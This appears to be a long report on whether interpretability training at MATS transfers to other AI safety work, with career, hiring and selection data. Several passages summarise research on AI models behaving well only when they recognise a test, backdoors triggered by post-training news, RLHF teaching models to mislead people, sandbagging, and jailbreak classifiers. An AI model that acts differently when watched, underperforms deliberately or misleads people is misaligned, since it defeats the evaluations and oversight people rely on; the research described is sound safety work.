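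Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Interpretability researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. They then subtracted it while the model ran:

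h′ = h − c·v

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction (a steering vector), and c sets how much of it to remove. With the model less aware that it was in a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The researchers understood very little about how Sonnet recognized tests. They succeeded because they were practiced at changing a model's activations and checking the effects. But they were professionals at a leading company, so their success doesn't show whether ten weeks at MATS gives a beginner anything similar. DeepMind's team also has an interest in concluding that people with its own background are useful.

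### What a project exercises

Suppose a trainee wants to know whether an open model represents the fact that a request is harmful. She has to get the model running, collect harmful and harmless requests, save the activations and train a probe. Even if the probe is right 95% of the time, it may only have picked up on words such as "bomb". So she needs a control, such as a set of harmless questions about bath bombs, and a baseline, such as a simple classifier that only counts words. If the baseline is right 94% of the time, the probe has added almost nothing.

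She then tests for causation by steering the model along the probe's direction and checking whether it refuses more requests. She repeats this with a random direction of the same length, because if that has the same effect, she may only have disrupted the model. Finally, she has to write this up so that a skeptical reader can see which explanations she ruled out.

Someone testing whether an AI agent behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching faces much the same problems as an interpretability researcher. Both have to change one thing at a time, rule out mundane explanations and compare their results with a simple baseline. DeepMind's team sees little difference between designing a careful activation patching experiment and choosing the best small edit to a prompt. The team also concedes that this scientific mindset is not unique to interpretability.

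Trainees at MATS have used interpretability tools in projects on other subjects. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, which MATS lists as a paper by its Summer 2024 trainees, is about hidden behaviors that a model shows only after its release. The researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Probes distinguished past events from future ones with 90% accuracy, and steering the model's internal representation of the date changed how often the hidden behavior appeared.

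*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another paper on the list, had less success with probes. It found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. Probing, a leading method for detecting deliberately planted deception, did not generalize to this unintended kind. A trainee who has used probes is better prepared to try them on a problem like this and perhaps to expect them to fail.

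A project gives trainees a chance to learn good habits but doesn't guarantee that they will. Even the experienced researchers on DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 measuring mostly how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations with only a few active features. The team later decided that it would have progressed much faster by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. A beginner can easily spend all ten weeks of a project on the wrong measure.

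Trainees whose projects were not mainly about interpretability also report learning general research skills. Alex Turner, who co-leads the Shard stream at MATS, publishes comments from his former trainees. One, who worked on making models forget dangerous knowledge, credits a mentor with showing him how to "design, code, and run experiments efficiently" and how to write well. Another, who worked on stopping models from exploiting flaws in their instructions, learned to form concrete hypotheses and test them. The general-training argument may therefore apply equally to interpretability and the subjects it competes with.

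### What a project usually leaves out

Most interpretability projects start with a model that someone else trained. Trainees may never have to split a training run across hundreds of GPUs, recover when some of them fail, or work out why a model suddenly got worse halfway through. Training a probe or a small sparse autoencoder teaches them some of the same concepts, but very little about running systems at that scale.

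She also rarely writes production software. Research code usually has to work for only a few months, for one or two people. Engineers who maintain a monitor for a company's deployed model have to worry about speed, outages and changes that other teams make. Some trainees do get this kind of experience, as Joseph Bloom did by helping maintain TransformerLens and SAE Lens, which other researchers relied on.

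Evaluating AI agents requires still other skills. An agent may take hundreds of steps, use a web browser and write files, and the evaluator has to build a safe environment for it and decide whether it completed the task. In the indirect-object experiment, by contrast, the answer is a single word. DeepMind's team says that most interpretability techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long written reasoning. A trainee who has practised only on small models and short sentences has not encountered much of what makes current systems hard to study.

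After its extension phase of April to July 2024, MATS asked trainees which skills they lacked. Trainees wanted more help with managing experimental results, sharing a software environment with teammates, and using reinforcement learning to train language models. They also found research methods and the details of machine learning code harder than basic programming. At least 60% of exit survey respondents worried about whether they were ready for technical jobs, partly because they believed top AI companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience.

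These trainees came from several subjects, so interpretability isn't the only cause. Interpretability trainees praised their tools and tutorials, including Nanda's preliminary course. Evaluations trainees had begun to get similar support from Inspect, a testing framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops.

### From interpretability to other safety work

Cody Rushing moved from interpretability to control. As a MATS trainee, he worked with Nanda on self-repair, the compensation researchers had seen in GPT-2 small's backup heads. Rushing and Nanda disabled individual attention heads in several kinds of model as the models processed varied text like their training data. They found self-repair there too, but it was incomplete and erratic, and on some prompts later parts of the network overcorrected.

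Rushing then worked on AI control with Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research while still an undergraduate, according to MATS's *Cody Rushing*. He has since joined Redwood's technical staff, and MATS lists him as a mentor for research on control, scheming and deception. The habit of checking whether the rest of a system has compensated for a change is also useful in control research. But Redwood may have valued his programming or general ability more than anything he learned about attention heads.

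The technical connection is much easier to see in Hoagy Cunningham's work. As a MATS trainee, he was the first author of an influential paper on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) showed that the method found features easier to interpret than those from other approaches. Cunningham and his colleagues also used the features to trace the indirect-object behavior in finer detail than earlier work had. Cunningham later joined Anthropic, where he was one of many co-authors of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

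After that he moved to safeguards. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists him on *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on defending models against universal jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards on many different requests. Classifiers that screen conversations cost money to run, because a second model has to read text that the main model has already processed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried using the main model's activations instead. One version was a simple probe:

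score = w·h + b

where h is again the list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. If h contains 8,000 numbers, the score takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with a billion parameters would take about two billion, or 125,000 times as many. (These sizes are only an illustration.) Cunningham and colleagues found that such probes, or retraining only the last layers of the model, could perform about as well as much larger dedicated classifiers.

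This is good evidence that interpretability skills can be useful elsewhere, because he used a basic interpretability tool to solve a practical problem in another field. It is weaker evidence of what MATS taught him, since he had also worked on Anthropic's interpretability research in between.

Lisa Thiergart moved further from her original subject. At MATS, she and Turner worked on steering language models by adding a vector to their activations, using GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model beginners usually study. According to Turner, she later became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. She is now a senior director at the SL5 task force, which works on protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers. Her early research may have taught her how to judge technical work, but steering vectors have no obvious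 use in her current job.

Bloom stayed much closer to interpretability. After training in Nanda's stream, he became head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, MATS reports. His team has studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, and how researchers might detect it. He has moved from building tools for looking inside models to government research on whether people can monitor them. His career supports the case for interpretability itself more than the claim that it is good training for other subjects.

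Some of the people who made these moves already had strong skills. Bloom has degrees in computational biology and statistics. Marius Hobbhahn, who published interpretability research during the program before founding Apollo Research, had done a PhD in machine learning. MATS and Turner also have reason to publicize successful alumni. These careers show that trainees can change subjects, but not how many have tried and failed.

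Daniel Tan, another interpretability researcher, moved from mechanistic to "prosaic" interpretability, by which he means more empirical safety work, because the old questions no longer interested him enough. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024), he writes that he cares about a model's goals and beliefs. How a network adds numbers matters to him only if the findings or techniques help explain higher-level reasoning. On his account, someone could leave mechanistic interpretability and keep using its techniques, but have little use for the particular circuits they had studied.

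### Papers and what they prove

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for the 2024 extension. It reports that 75% of those accepted, or about 27 people, published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. It also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed or conference paper, but describes this in one place as a share of all the trainees (about 21 people) and in another as a share of those who had published (about 15). The surveys behind the retrospective were also small, with 16 responses at the end of the extension and 18 about five months later.

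A later count supports the 75% figure. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* includes 25 people from that extension, 19 of whom (76%) had at least one publication. Of the 26 people in the same records who had done only the main program, 14 (54%) had published. Over that cohort and the next two, 87 of 104 extension trainees (84%) had published, compared with 59 of 95 others (62%).

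The extra four months probably helped, since many trainees said they had only just built momentum by the end of the main program. But trainees needed a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan to get an extension, so those who got one were more likely to publish anyway.

MATS doesn't break down either set of results by topic. Interpretability was the largest subject in the cohort that went into the 2024 extension, so interpretability trainees must have written some of the papers, but their publication rate could be higher or lower than everyone else's. Nanda's record is the closest thing to a result for interpretability alone. He told applicants in 2025 that almost all the trainees in his recent cohorts had published a joint first-author conference paper. But he selects trainees through a demanding process, so his success rate partly reflects whom he picks.

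Even a high publication rate would be weak evidence that trainees learn general research skills, because a good paper on sparse autoencoders mainly shows that its author can do research on that topic. Rocket and colleagues report that, before the extension, mentors assessed 56 trainees from the same cohort and thought that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but that only 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. Competition for jobs explains some of that gap, but the jobs may also require engineering skills that writing a paper doesn't.

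### What mentors look for

If interpretability and control required exactly the same skills, mentors in both subjects would presumably choose similar applicants. MATS's analysis of its Summer 2026 selection suggests that they don't. It used a statistical model to estimate how five scores affected an applicant's chance that at least one stream in an area would rank them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₃z₃ + b₄z₄ + b₅z₅

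Here p is the chance of being ranked, a is a constant, and each z is one of the applicant's five scores, measured in standard deviations from the average. A standard deviation measures how widely scores usually vary. Because all five scores are on this scale, we can compare their coefficients, the b values. A coefficient of zero means that the score made no difference after adjusting for the other four.

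| Research area | Mathematics | Software engineering | Machine learning engineering | Relevant research skills | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | +1.16 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.81 | +0.21 |
| Oversight and control | +0.15 | +0.49 | +0.23 | +0.25 | +0.46 |
| Evaluations | −0.11 | +0.14 | +0.31 | +0.10 | −0.43 |

Suppose an applicant has a 7% chance that an interpretability stream will rank her. Her odds are 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. In the model, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher would multiply those odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2, and raise her chance to 19%. The same improvement in software engineering would raise her chance from 7% to less than 8%. For an applicant with a 7% chance in oversight and control, a one-standard-deviation improvement would raise it to 8% if it were in mathematics and 11% if it were in software engineering.

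Someone who appeals to interpretability mentors may therefore appeal less to control mentors. However, machine learning engineering has the same coefficient in both areas, +0.23, and a similar one in evaluations. This is some evidence of a fairly small core of shared skills.

The differences in the table may be less certain than they look. MATS had complete scores for only 325 of the 604 interpretability applicants, and at most 41 of them were successful. The table has no margins of error, and because MATS standardized the scores separately within each area, a standard deviation in mathematics may be a different size in each row. MATS had also screened applicants on a combined score before they reached the streams. An interpretability mentor might require competent programming but not need to select for it, because nearly all the remaining applicants could program.

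Nanda's stream is missing too, and his choices seem to differ from MATS's. Fourteen of his trainees had scored too low to pass the second stage of MATS's review, but streams ranked 57% of them, mostly through his separate process, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. The absence of his stream matters because many people have his group in mind when they call interpretability good training for beginners.

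The coefficients describe what applicants had before the program. A mentor might choose people with strong mathematics because she would rather teach them to program. Her trainees could then learn more software engineering than those of a control mentor who accepted only good engineers.

The skills that get people into MATS may not be the ones that help them there. In three earlier cohorts, applicants with higher scores on a standard coding test were more likely to get in. But MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations between −0.18 and +0.02 between those scores and mentors' later ratings, where zero means no relationship. The correlations may be weak partly because mentors rated only people who had been good enough to get in. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that larger sets of information from applications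 explained 8% to 34% of the variation in the ratings. The rest could reflect what trainees learned, how well they got on with their mentors, or luck.

MATS makes a rough judgment about how well research experience transfers when it scores applicants. Research skills make up half of the combined score. They count in full if an applicant's experience closely matches the streams she applies to, at 85% if it is in an adjacent field, and at 60% if it is in a distant one. If MATS treats interpretability as adjacent to control, an interpretability researcher applying to control streams loses at most 7.5% of the maximum score. The 85% and 60% figures are MATS's assumptions, though, and no study of former trainees supports them.

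### What alumni credit, and what a fair test would need

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni and asked how the program had helped them. MATS counted these answers:

| How MATS helped | Alumni who gave this answer |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
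| Other | 6 |

Skill was the most common answer, which fits the general-training argument. But a stronger CV, connections and references together got 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. (There were 126 answers, so some people gave more than one.) A trainee might move from interpretability to control because a mentor recommended her, without having learned anything especially useful for control.

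Alumni chose whether to answer the survey, and those with successful careers were probably more likely to do so. MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound on the program's effect. The results also combine all research topics, so they can't show whether interpretability trainees learned more than others.

The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar people who trained in something else. Applicants whom both interpretability and control streams ranked would be a good place to start, because they were good enough for either subject and some end up in each. People on the waiting list would be useful too, because a motivated programmer with a coding agent might learn a lot in ten weeks without any program.

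Mentors' ratings aren't precise enough for this comparison. MATS asks mentors to rate domain skills, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but 60–70% of the variation comes from a single overall impression, so a mentor who likes a trainee's work tends to rate everything highly.

A practical test would be better. During selection for the Summer 2026 cohort, 87 applicants took a take-home test that Anthropic designed, and MATS's combined score barely predicted their results (a correlation of 0.05). MATS could give trainees a similar test before and after the program, using a task unfamiliar to all of them, such as finding the flaws in an evaluation of an AI agent. Graders could mark it without knowing what each trainee had studied.

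MATS would have to combine several cohorts to detect a moderate difference, because with 20 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between average scores. If interpretability trainees then improved as much as control trainees, and both improved more than people on the waiting list, that would solidly support the general-training argument. If control trainees improved much more, a beginner who wanted to keep her options open would do better to start with control.

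## Where interpretability trainees find work

Interpretability researchers can now work for AI companies, a government institute, nonprofits, universities and at least one company that specializes in the subject. But MATS alone probably trains more interpretability researchers each year than these employers hire straight from a fellowship. The employers are also short of senior people to supervise newcomers.

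### The employers

In 2024, Nanda thought Anthropic's team was clearly a fantastic place to do mechanistic interpretability, and that the teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he works, were decent options. He named Apollo Research and various university groups as the main alternatives.

Trainees now have more alternatives. By September 2026, MATS listed 28 employers and academic groups that its alumni had joined. Many, such as RAND, mostly do other work, but several have an obvious use for interpretability researchers. These include the UK AI Security Institute, the Alignment Research Center and David Bau's group at Northeastern University, which studies how language models work inside.

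People from other streams also go into interpretability work. Jesse Hoogland, who now runs Timaeus, was in a MATS stream on deceptive AI under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. While there, he became interested in how models develop during training. Nina Panickssery, another of Hubinger's trainees, wrote a paper on steering the open model Llama 2 through its activations, then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. Interpretability trainees therefore compete for jobs with people who would not be counted in interpretability streams.

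The specialist company is Goodfire, where the MATS mentor Lee Sharkey works. Goodfire lists 18 pieces of research from January to mid-June 2026, two of which cover the same paper, compared with 16 for all of 2025. That suggests the company is growing, although output is a poor measure of its headcount. Some of the work is plainly about safety, such as detecting when a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Other projects use interpretability to study genetic variants, signs of Alzheimer's disease and new materials. Someone who takes a job there may therefore stay in interpretability but leave AI safety, at least part of the time.

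Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, was doubling. These rates are of little use without team sizes, which are harder to find, because a team of 10 that triples adds 20 people, while a team of 50 adds 100. Anthropic's interpretability team is also separate from alignment science, so the tripling figure doesn't cover it.

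### What the alumni surveys count as work

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) answered. Of these, 35 (49%) were working or interning on AI alignment, and another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. One was working on AI capabilities.

The first two groups add up to 78% of respondents, but more than half of the roughly 157 alumni didn't answer the survey. The share of all alumni in the field could have been anywhere from 36%, if every nonrespondent had left, to 90%, if none had. People with good news are usually more willing to reply, so the true share was probably below 78%.

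"Independent" is the less informative of the two labels. It could describe a researcher with a year's grant and a regular collaborator, or someone living on savings and applying for jobs. Many trainees received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their projects, but these were temporary, with no guarantee of renewal.

Some of these people were probably between jobs. Jay Bailey, for example, got funding after MATS for an independent research project with someone he had met there, and later worked at the UK AI Security Institute. People can also use the word "independent" loosely. MATS lists Robert Krzyzanowski under Poseidon Research, but he calls himself an independent researcher working mainly on mechanistic interpretability in his own profile.

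Later figures have the same problem. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of the program's 446 alumni had taken permanent jobs in AI safety, then explained that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. One MATS announcement applies the 80% figure to alumni generally. Elsewhere, MATS limits it to people who finished before 2025, which is more believable because many later trainees would still have been in their funded extensions.

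By September 2026, the number of participants had risen to 631, and MATS reported that 75% of alumni were working in the field, down from its earlier figure. Jobs might have become harder to find, or MATS might just have started to include more recent alumni, who had had less time to look.

MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni can't establish where interpretability trainees find work. In an unsigned analysis of the answers, MATS reports that all 18 respondents from the latest cohort work at leading AI companies and that 94% of them work at AI safety organizations. The written summary gives the share working at safety nonprofits and companies as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. These figures are consistent only under unusual definitions, so the employer figures are best ignored.

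A few alumni go on to more training. An analysis of the careers of 218 MATS participants found that 15 (7%) had done another fellowship afterwards. This may be a sensible next step, but a survey could easily count it as work in AI safety.

None of these surveys separates interpretability trainees from the rest. These trainees might do better than average, because three rich companies have interpretability teams, or worse, because more people trained in the subject.

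### How many openings for how many trainees?

By a rough estimate, MATS trains 48 to 120 interpretability researchers a year. This assumes that each of the three fellowships it now runs each year has 80 to 120 trainees, and that between a fifth and a third of them work on interpretability.

Openings are harder to estimate. The field had roughly 500 technical researchers in early 2024. At the 25% annual growth rate Kidd cites, it would have about 870 by late 2026 and add about 220 jobs over the following year. Replacing people who leave might add up to 80 more openings.

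| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability trainees at MATS per year | 48 | 120 | Three cohorts, with a fifth to a third in the subject |
| Technical safety posts to fill per year | 220 | 300 | 25% growth, plus replacements |
| Share of those posts in interpretability | 20% | 35% | Assumption |
| Share open to people straight from a fellowship | 50% | 50% | Assumption |
| Interpretability openings for new trainees per year | 22 | 53 | Product of the three rows above |

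The number of trainees per opening could be from slightly less than one to more than five. The middle of each range gives a little over two.

The middle estimate depends most on the assumption that newcomers can get half of the posts. It would fall to about 1.5 trainees per opening if they could get 80%, and rise to almost five if they could get only a quarter, with the rest going to experienced people.

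The estimate leaves out graduates of PhD programs and other fellowships, who want the same jobs. It also excludes trainees who start a PhD, found an organization or move to another subject, who may be as numerous as those graduates. Extensions make little difference in the long run, since they only delay most trainees' job searches by 6 to 12 months.

Five trainees per opening seems too high an estimate for the past. If four fifths of early alumni work on AI safety, most of them found work in the field, though not necessarily in the subject they trained in. But the number of candidates could grow faster than the number of jobs. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year. If applications grew by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants per job would rise by 73% in three years.

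Much of that competition for jobs takes place before training begins, because MATS turns away most of the people who might otherwise compete. Kidd estimated that its latest program accepted 4% or 5% of the people who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular streams.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

Employers need different kinds of researcher for different posts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a May 2024 MATS report by Carson Jones, Ryan Kidd and colleagues, describes three types. It draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and others, each lasting between half an hour and two hours.

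Connectors link theories about AI risk to experiments that could test them, and sometimes open up a new line of research. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop AI control, is one example. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute, but are most useful for managing people and projects.

| Employer | What it wanted most in 2024 | What came next |
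|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical nonprofits and companies with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Those with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research (according to its funders) | Iterators | Connectors |

Interpretability training mostly produces iterators. The two interpretability researchers whom Jones, Kidd and colleagues name as examples, Nanda and Olah, are both iterators. A student who patches one attention head after another, sees the results in seconds and decides what to try next is practicing what an iterator does. Beginners who choose a problem from Nanda's list get less practice at inventing a research agenda.

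The categories are loose, as acknowledged in the report. Olah and Nanda did much to define mechanistic interpretability as a field, which sounds more like a connector's work. Hoogland trained on other people's agendas and then helped start his own.

Hiring demand in 2024 suited interpretability trainees well. Many of the people interviewed wanted roughly 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. AI companies had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. MATS decided to favor iterators in its own selection, partly because they were easier to recognize, train and place in jobs.

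One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it needs. Most small safety organizations began with one connector's idea, so the founder is unlikely to want another connector. This is a good reason not to use the interviews to judge what the field needs. They are more reliable for judging who would get hired, which is what matters to a trainee looking for a job.

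A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the report for a different reason. In the spring of 2024, the team considered managers its most important hires because it expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. It had trouble finding people who had managed researchers or engineers and were enthusiastic about its agenda. It also badly wanted research engineers. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team's paper on sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet, would have been impossible without people who could solve hard engineering problems.

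One of the report's authors replied that a new manager makes room for five to ten iterators. On that estimate, Anthropic's shortage of managers also limited the number of posts for interpretability trainees. If the team failed to hire two managers, it might have had to turn away 10 to 20 researchers it could otherwise have used.

The same author guessed that trainees in evaluations, demonstrations of dangerous behavior, oversight and control could become strong research engineers, but did not mention interpretability trainees. The author also thought an experimental project was probably great preparation if the researcher had to build a lot of the tools for it. Good free software makes interpretability easy to start, but it also lets trainees finish a project without building much. Those who contribute to the software, as Bloom did, have more to show employers.

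### Why trainees want to work at AI companies

Akash found it striking that trainees most wanted to meet Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI at the 2024 career fair. He thought many of the trainees could do more good at a government institute, an evaluations organization or a new project.

Nanda defended MATS trainees' choice to work at AI companies, while admitting that he was biased as a DeepMind employee. He thought that alignment teams at these companies generally did useful work, and that whichever company first built AI as capable as people would need an excellent alignment team. Some research requires direct access to the most capable models. Trainees are also early in their careers, and he expected them to learn more engineering from people at these companies than elsewhere. The companies also had most of the best teams for trainees who wanted to continue in interpretability.

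He was much less keen on inexperienced researchers starting organizations, because it is very hard to succeed. Funding was also a problem. Another participant suggested that a new group could start with $300,000, enough to cover pay and computing for three people for nine months, or about $11,000 per person per month. Kidd thought this was on the low side. MATS offered each of its autumn 2026 fellows more than that, $13,000 a month in stipend and computing budget. By January 2026, Kidd was more optimistic about funding and said that the field strongly needed founders.

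Part of Nanda's case has weakened since 2024. He described the UK AI Security Institute as a good place for evaluations but little else, and it now has a team that works partly on interpretability. Goodfire is another possible employer. Researchers can also do a lot of interpretability on open models, so his argument about access is stronger for studying how a company's newest model behaves than for understanding attention heads. His point about learning from experienced colleagues still seems right, particularly for a trainee whose only research is a ten-week project.

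Pay probably matters too. Kidd guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company earns around $350,000 a year. He estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI earn $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought that might have gone up. Some nonprofits pay much more. METR, which tests what AI models can do, offers over $300,000 for most roles. A trainee who chooses Anthropic over a small nonprofit may therefore be doing so for better colleagues, double the salary or both.

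Akash's best argument was that AI companies are popular and rich enough to find good people without MATS. Kidd replied that a stronger pool of applicants would probably lead the companies to hire more safety researchers overall. Who is right depends on whether teams are short of approved posts or good candidates. If a team has ten posts and only six candidates who are good enough, another strong trainee fills a post that would have stayed empty. If it already has plenty of good candidates, she takes a job that someone slightly weaker would have had.

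Hiring seems to be limited both by a shortage of qualified candidates and by caps on headcount. Hiring managers told Kidd that they had the money and the need to hire but that candidates fell short of their standard. In interviews in late 2025, however, some larger organizations said that they could have supervised more people but that internal headcount limits had stopped them from hiring.

### What employers lacked in late 2025

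Those interviews were for an update to the 2024 report. John Teichman wrote the update for MATS after 23 conversations with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He summarized his impressions and didn't count answers, so it can't show how common each view was.

The most serious shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. An organization may have the money for five junior researchers but only one person with time to guide them. It therefore looks for somebody who can work almost alone from the start, and a bad hire uses up supervision time that it can't replace.

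This makes a trusted reference worth more than a degree or even a paper. One complaint about ordinary academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant." A mentor who has supervised 20 trainees, and whose judgment the employer already knows, can say that this one is among the best three. Interpretability trainees may have an advantage because Nanda has supervised many people and works at one of the companies they want to join. But if he supervises eight people in a round, he can rank only some of them among his best.

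Organizations also wanted better evidence that trainees could work independently. A three-month project often doesn't show whether a trainee had good ideas or merely carried out her mentor's. Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others suggested work trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce little research.

The most discouraging finding for interpretability trainees is about jobs at AI companies, which separate safety research from the work of putting it into their products. The product work might involve making a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. These jobs require senior engineering skills, and companies usually fill them with engineers who already know their systems. That leaves mainly the research jobs for people from fellowships. The update's example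 of expertise that could help an outsider get a research job is evaluating language models, not interpretability.

Technical employers also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase and coordinate with other teams. They considered research taste perhaps the most important quality and the hardest to teach. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance.

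### Whether coding agents have reduced the need for juniors

The iterators employers wanted in 2024 spent much of their time writing code and running experiments. Coding agents can now do a good deal of this work. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own.

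Senior engineers got more out of coding agents than junior engineers did. They noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it what to change. Junior engineers were more likely to accept the code, which someone later had to rewrite. So agents may raise the standard beginners have to meet, even though they make it easier to produce code that runs.

The same could easily happen in interpretability. An agent can write the code to patch every attention head in GPT-2 small and plot the results. A beginner who reports the scores without checking whether a patch merely broke the model adds very little to the agent's work.

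However, Teichman reports more on what employers expect than on what they have done. The organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, or roughly between late 2027 and 2030, but they still strongly preferred iterators when they were interviewed. There is no count of junior safety posts before and after coding agents became common, so it is too early to say that the agents have already reduced them.

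Employers and MATS also disagree about who will replace the iterators. A majority of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because someone would still have to decide what the agents should work on. Kidd, speaking on The Cognitive Revolution a few weeks after the interviews ended, thought amplifiers would probably be the most sought after in the next year or two. He expected managing people and AI systems to matter more as technical skills became less scarce.

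Neither forecast has much of a track record. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, someone who had worked on the update replied that MATS had not formally checked. Their impression was that the three types were still useful but the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still wanted iterators but admitted that agents would probably take over most of those skills within a few years. The companies were starting to look for a mix of iterator and connector, or at least for iterators with exceptional taste.

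The median MATS fellow is 27, and a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree. Many young researchers have an advantage, Kidd pointed out, because they have used the newest AI tools constantly, while some experienced engineers have spent years in jobs where they hardly used them. Some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews, which should help people who are good at directing it. In January 2026, MATS was still using a coding test meant to detect AI use, though it was considering alternatives.

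If agents do replace much of the work that juniors once did, employers will have less reason to train juniors. A senior researcher with a few spare hours a week might rather direct several agents than supervise one beginner. That would save time in the short run, but today's beginners could become senior researchers and relieve the shortage of supervisors. Fellowships would have to take over more of the training, and philanthropists would have to pay for it.

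## Whether too many trainees went into one agenda

A common complaint about philanthropically funded AI safety training is that too many trainees went into interpretability, at least until 2024, and that some of them would have done more good in other subjects. Someone can agree with this and still think interpretability is the most valuable subject in AI safety.

### The value of one more trainee

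The argument depends on how much one more person would add to each subject, which economists call marginal value. This value usually falls as a subject grows, because early researchers take the best problems and the mentors with the most time, while later ones get smaller problems or repeat each other's work.

Suppose a program divides 30 trainees between interpretability and AI control. The nth trainee adds 30 − n units of value in interpretability and 20 − n in control. Interpretability is the better subject in this example, because its nth trainee adds 10 more units than control's for every n.

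| Trainees in interpretability / control | Value of all 30 | Last interpretability trainee adds | Next control trainee would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 / 6 | 519 | 6 | 13 |
| 22 / 8 | 531 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 535 | 10 | 9 |
| 15 / 15 | 510 | 15 | 4 |

With 24 people in interpretability and six in control, the average interpretability trainee adds 17.5 units and the average control trainee 16.5. A funder who looked only at the averages might send even more people into interpretability. But the 24th interpretability trainee adds only 6 units, while a seventh control trainee would add 13, so moving one person gains 7. In general, moving someone from interpretability (I) to control (C) adds value when

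V_C(n_C + 1) − V_C(n_C) > V_I(n_I) − V_I(n_I − 1)

where n is the number of trainees in a subject and V is the value of all their work.

The best split in the example is 20 to 10, so a subject can have two thirds of the trainees without having too many. An even split is worse than the program's original, lopsided one. The original split loses only 16 units out of 535, or 3%, because moving the last few trainees adds very little. Critics could therefore be right that interpretability was overstaffed even if the loss was small.

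Nobody has measured how the value of an additional trainee changes as more people join a research agenda. MATS's executives asked a related question when they compared how much each mentor would gain from one more trainee, but comparing mentors can miss what happens across a whole subject. For example, five mentors may each have a good use for a third trainee, even if the five new projects are all variations on the same sparse autoencoder paper.

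### Segerie's alternatives

Segerie's complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* was largely that many people working on interpretability could reduce the risks of AI more in other ways. He was more confident of this for junior researchers than for senior ones, and he still thought some people should work on interpretability. Interpretability streams were among the most competitive at MATS, and he wrote that people who tried hard to get in and failed were disappointed and lost motivation.

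His alternatives included benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, attacks that expose weaknesses in models, and technical work to support regulation. On the regulatory work, he quoted governance researcher Richard Ngo's claim that a complete beginner could plausibly advance the field's knowledge within six months. That claim is about marginal value. A newcomer to a nearly empty field can soon write the best existing paper on a question, which is much harder on a topic that dozens of other trainees have already studied.

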